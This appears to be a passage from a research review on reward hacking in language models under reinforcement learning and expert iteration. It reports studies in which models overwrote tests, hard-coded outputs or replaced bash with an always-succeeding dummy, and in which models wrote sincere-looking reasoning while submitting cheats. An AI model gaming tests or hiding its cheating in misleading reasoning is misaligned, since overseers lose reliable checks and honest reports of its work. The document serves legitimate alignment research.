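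Both models learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs from a file, and Kimi most often hard-coded the outputs. Gaming also spread to held-out tasks, including the School of Reward Hacks prompts and a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong program. On a new task about speeding up parallel computations, GPT-OSS gamed more often as training on the other tasks continued, mostly with a cheat the researchers had not expected.

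The cheating spread only to a limited extent. In a maze task, the models could have found the file with the reward function and exploited it, but they rarely looked for it, though they succeeded when they did. Usually they tried the first cheat they came across and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of cheats and a mild preference for using them in training, but not a general drive to seek reward.

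Broad misalignment hardly appeared. Scores on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed close to zero, except on a monitor test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant change. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that described gaming as a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Gaming fell briefly and then recovered, and misalignment did not increase. But this was a weaker test than using the prompt from the start, because they added it partway through training, when the model already gamed habitually and had less to unlearn in order to disobey the prompt.

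### The insecure-code control

Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned both models on insecure code, and both became broadly misaligned. This control shows that the models can develop emergent misalignment and that the tests can detect it, so the near-zero scores after reinforcement learning are informative.

Comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with models trained by reinforcement learning does not show that fine-tuning causes more misalignment. The insecure code came from prepared examples, while the reinforcement-learning samples came from the models themselves. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user also harms that user, but cheating to pass a test may not. A better comparison would fine-tune the original GPT-OSS on cheating transcripts from its reinforcement-learning run. If that copy became misaligned, the training method would be responsible; otherwise, the kind of cheating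 would be the more likely reason. A third group, fine-tuned on filtered samples from the original model, would test expert iteration directly.

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for the missing misalignment, and the other studies allow a partial test of each.

One possible explanation is that these models resist misalignment under reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt this, partly because of the insecure-code result and partly because the AISI team found some misalignment in GPT-OSS. But most of that misalignment was in the 20-billion-parameter version. Misalignment in GPT-OSS 120B increased only minimally in the prompted setting, and decreased significantly when the AISI team combined prompts with documents. The explanation therefore looks stronger for the 120B model than Yudelson and Ivanov allow. It would also fit the hypothesis from the o3-mini experiments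 that the starting model matters more when it writes its own training samples.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a varied set of cheats learns them as separate tricks, while a model trained on two or three cheats that always work learns to cheat in general. The strong result on Llama, with only two cheats, fits this explanation. Golechha and colleagues predict the opposite, that more variety would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward and so cause more misalignment. Neither team varied the number of cheats while holding the model fixed, so the question is open.

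The remaining explanations are less convincing. Training almost entirely on software tasks can't be the reason, because the Llama and Olmo runs also used only code. The prompted Llama runs produced misalignment without synthetic documents, so those aren't necessary, although a prompt that names the cheats may have a similar effect. Too little training is possible in principle, particularly for Kimi, which the researchers found hard to tune. But GPT-OSS gamed its tasks robustly, and Llama needed only 24 steps.

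Published results may also overstate how often reinforcement learning causes broad misalignment. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said they knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce it by rewarding gaming. If that is right, an expert-iteration experiment that finds gaming without broad misalignment may be reproducing the usual result of reinforcement learning.

### Cheats that appear during training

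Wong and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest record of a model discovering a cheat, in a small experiment on Qwen3-4B. They gave the model LeetCode programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that it could define that function itself and overwrite the real tests. Before training, Qwen cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every GRPO run with 256 answers per step, it discovered the cheat after about 80 to 100 steps. By step 200 it gamed 79 percent of evaluation problems, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests.

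The length of the run mattered, because a run that stopped at step 50 would have shown almost no gaming. The difficulty for expert iteration would have been that correct solutions earn the reward too, not that cheats were too rare to sample. Eighty steps use 20,480 answers, and at the starting rate about 18 of them would contain the cheat or an attempt at it. But suppose honest answers succeed 10 percent of the time and the cheat always works. A filtered round would then keep roughly a hundred honest solutions for every cheat, and gaming would rise from 0.09 percent to just under 1 percent, so a single round would miss the effect almost entirely. Each further round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, so with unlimited samples gaming would reach about 47 percent after three rounds and 90 percent after four, which might be enough to reproduce the effect.

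In some of these runs, correct answers that also overwrote the tests became rarer late in training, and incorrect answers that overwrote the tests replaced them. Both kinds earned full marks, so the reward didn't favour this change, which may be drift of the kind described earlier. Wong and colleagues did not test for broad misalignment, so the experiment can't show whether such late changes affect how cheating spreads to other behaviour.

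In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, GPT-OSS 120B found a more drastic cheat in an environment designed so that no single trick would work on every task. Every test there was a command that passed if it returned a success code. The model learned to replace bash, the program that runs such commands, with a dummy that always reports success. Kimi also found a cheat that worked on every task. These universal cheats didn't displace the others, but Yudelson and Ivanov think they might have in a longer run.

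A single filtered round could include the bash replacement only if the starting model already produced it, and Yudelson and Ivanov don't report whether it did. Reinforcement learning can reach such a cheat in stages, because a model that often tampers with test files is more likely to try tampering with the program that runs them. Repeated filtered rounds could take the same route if each one samples from the latest model. Fresh sampling is therefore the most likely reason for any difference between the methods here, but this is a guess, because nobody has tried to reach the cheat with filtered rounds.

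*Countdown-Code* shows that an earlier stage of training can determine which cheat reinforcement learning amplifies. Only two of eight models learned to cheat on its number puzzle through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions passed the tests, but 1.2 percent did so by cheating. After this, most of the larger models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, some within 100 steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these solutions nearly always overrode the checking program, while a 3-billion-parameter one trained by reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach. The difference in size may partly explain this contrast. But when the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the larger model, it hardly cheated at any point during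 reinforcement learning.

Gaming can also disappear and return. In several long runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to almost zero, and it then learned to cheat again more robustly. They don't know why, but suspect it may be a fault in the training. A few rounds of expert iteration are unlikely to show anything similar, which could be an advantage if the collapse is only a fault.

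### Discarding answers or penalizing them

Wong and colleagues also came closest to testing the effect of negative samples in a gaming environment. They compared two ways of using a detector to stop the model from cheating. One penalized flagged answers, and the other left them out of the update, much as expert iteration leaves out unrewarded answers.

Penalizing flagged answers kept gaming at about zero when the detector was perfect. Discarding them instead let gaming rise to 0.9 percent, and correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests became steadily more common. Across detectors of varying accuracy, gaming exceeded 20 percent in four of the runs that discarded flagged answers and one of the runs that penalized them. Penalties also harmed the model's coding more when the detector was inaccurate, because they were applied to answers that hadn't gamed the tests.

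The same difference may matter when a researcher trains a model to cheat. If penalizing honest attempts weakens related honest habits more than discarding them does, cheating will spread less under expert iteration than it would under reinforcement learning. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment removed cheats from training and measured only gaming on similar problems. Repeating it with honest answers in place of cheats, and testing for broad misalignment at the end, would answer much of the question.

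### What the written reasoning admits

Golechha and colleagues noticed an effect of the KL penalty that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described. Without the penalty, Olmo models reasoned openly about the cheat before using it. With the penalty, they wrote what looked like a sincere attempt to solve the problem and then submitted a cheat, even though the system prompt had told them that their reasoning must match their output.

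In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), UK AISI repeated the comparison with three random seeds on Olmo 32B, and the penalty made the reasoning less honest each time. In a single pair of runs on Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70 percent of the reasoning was already misleading without the penalty, and almost all of it was misleading with the penalty.

The suggested mechanism relies on these cheats being simple enough to use without thinking them through. The reward depends only on the submitted program, so it puts little pressure on the reasoning. The KL penalty applies to every token, so it discourages reasoning that the reference model would seldom have written, including reasoning about cheating. The penalty therefore pushes the reasoning back towards the sincere problem-solving that is usual for the reference model, while the reward maintains the cheat. It has this effect even though it made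 up only 2 to 3 percent of the training loss.

Two further runs support this account. When UK AISI applied the penalty to the submitted program but not to the reasoning, misleading reasoning fell by about half, so the penalty on reasoning can't be the only cause. In the other run, UK AISI kept the full penalty but also subtracted half a point for misleading reasoning, compared with the four points it gave for passing the tests, and the reasoning became almost entirely honest.

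Expert iteration in its usual form would not reproduce this effect, because it has no KL penalty and trains on whatever reasoning came with the kept answers. Negative samples, fresh sampling and length can't explain the difference between the AISI runs, because all three were present both with and without the penalty. Many current reinforcement-learning runs also omit the penalty, so its absence doesn't make expert iteration a worse substitute for them.

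The effect could matter for how cheating spreads, because UK AISI found about three times as much misalignment in models that admitted the cheat as in models that hid it. The penalty also keeps a model closer to its starting point, which could reduce misalignment by itself. The run that rewarded honest reasoning is some evidence against this explanation, because it kept the penalty and still showed the higher rate. But its reasoning had moved further from the reference model, so the run doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

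Expert iteration would be better than reinforcement learning for testing whether it matters that a model admits the cheat in its reasoning. A researcher could collect cheats from one model, sort them by whether the reasoning admits the cheat, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each group with equal numbers of examples. Admitting the cheat is evidently not enough to cause broad misalignment in every model. In Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, but it stayed close to zero on their misalignment tests.

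Reasoning about cheating may also take time to develop. In a later study of early warning signs, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on cheats and sampled from it during training. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 successful cheats contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Later in training, this was true of only 32 of 192. The cheating looked accidental at first and became more deliberate. An experiment that filters only once at the start would train mostly on accidental cheats and might underestimate how far deliberate cheating spreads. Since the shift happened under fine-tuning, it doesn't require reinforcement learning, and repeated rounds of filtering and training could probably produce it.

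### When reinforcement learning fails to produce gaming

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning because the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier were too slow. Its researchers had tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixtures of their 26 types of loophole and different training settings, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to game faster when the prompt asked them to look for cheats, but the researchers rejected this option because it was too unlike ordinary training.

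EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of loophole and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for cheats, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35 percent of the new loopholes. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. Qwen models were therefore slow to take up cheating under both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is mild evidence that fine-tuning can predict which models will learn to cheat under reinforcement learning, but the Qwen models differed in size between the two experiments, and EleutherAI had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning.

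The later study of warning signs used fine-tuning for more practical reasons. Fine-tuning allowed many more experiments and gave a predictable learning curve, and GPT-OSS had compatibility problems with the reinforcement-learning software. These reasons are sensible, but the predictability is also a limitation. Because the researchers chose the cheats in advance, the experiment could not produce the unexpected cheats that make reinforcement learning worth monitoring.

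By August 2026, gaming had risen sharply in some of EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about the loopholes and then restored its ability to chat and code. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model succeeded in 2.1 percent of samples, compared with 0.9 percent for the ordinary model. Its unprompted cheats were mostly of the same three types that the ordinary model already used. GRPO on problems rich in those types led to near-total gaming within tens of steps, but gaming did not rise sharply on problem sets where those types were scarce.

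The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to a shortage of rewarded cheats, which also stopped two of the standard runs in the curriculum replication. At a gaming rate of 2.1 percent, expert iteration would need about 480 samples to collect ten cheats, which is feasible. Where cheats are too scarce for GRPO to amplify, expert iteration will face the same shortage, and researchers will need outside examples, prompts or documents to start the experiment.
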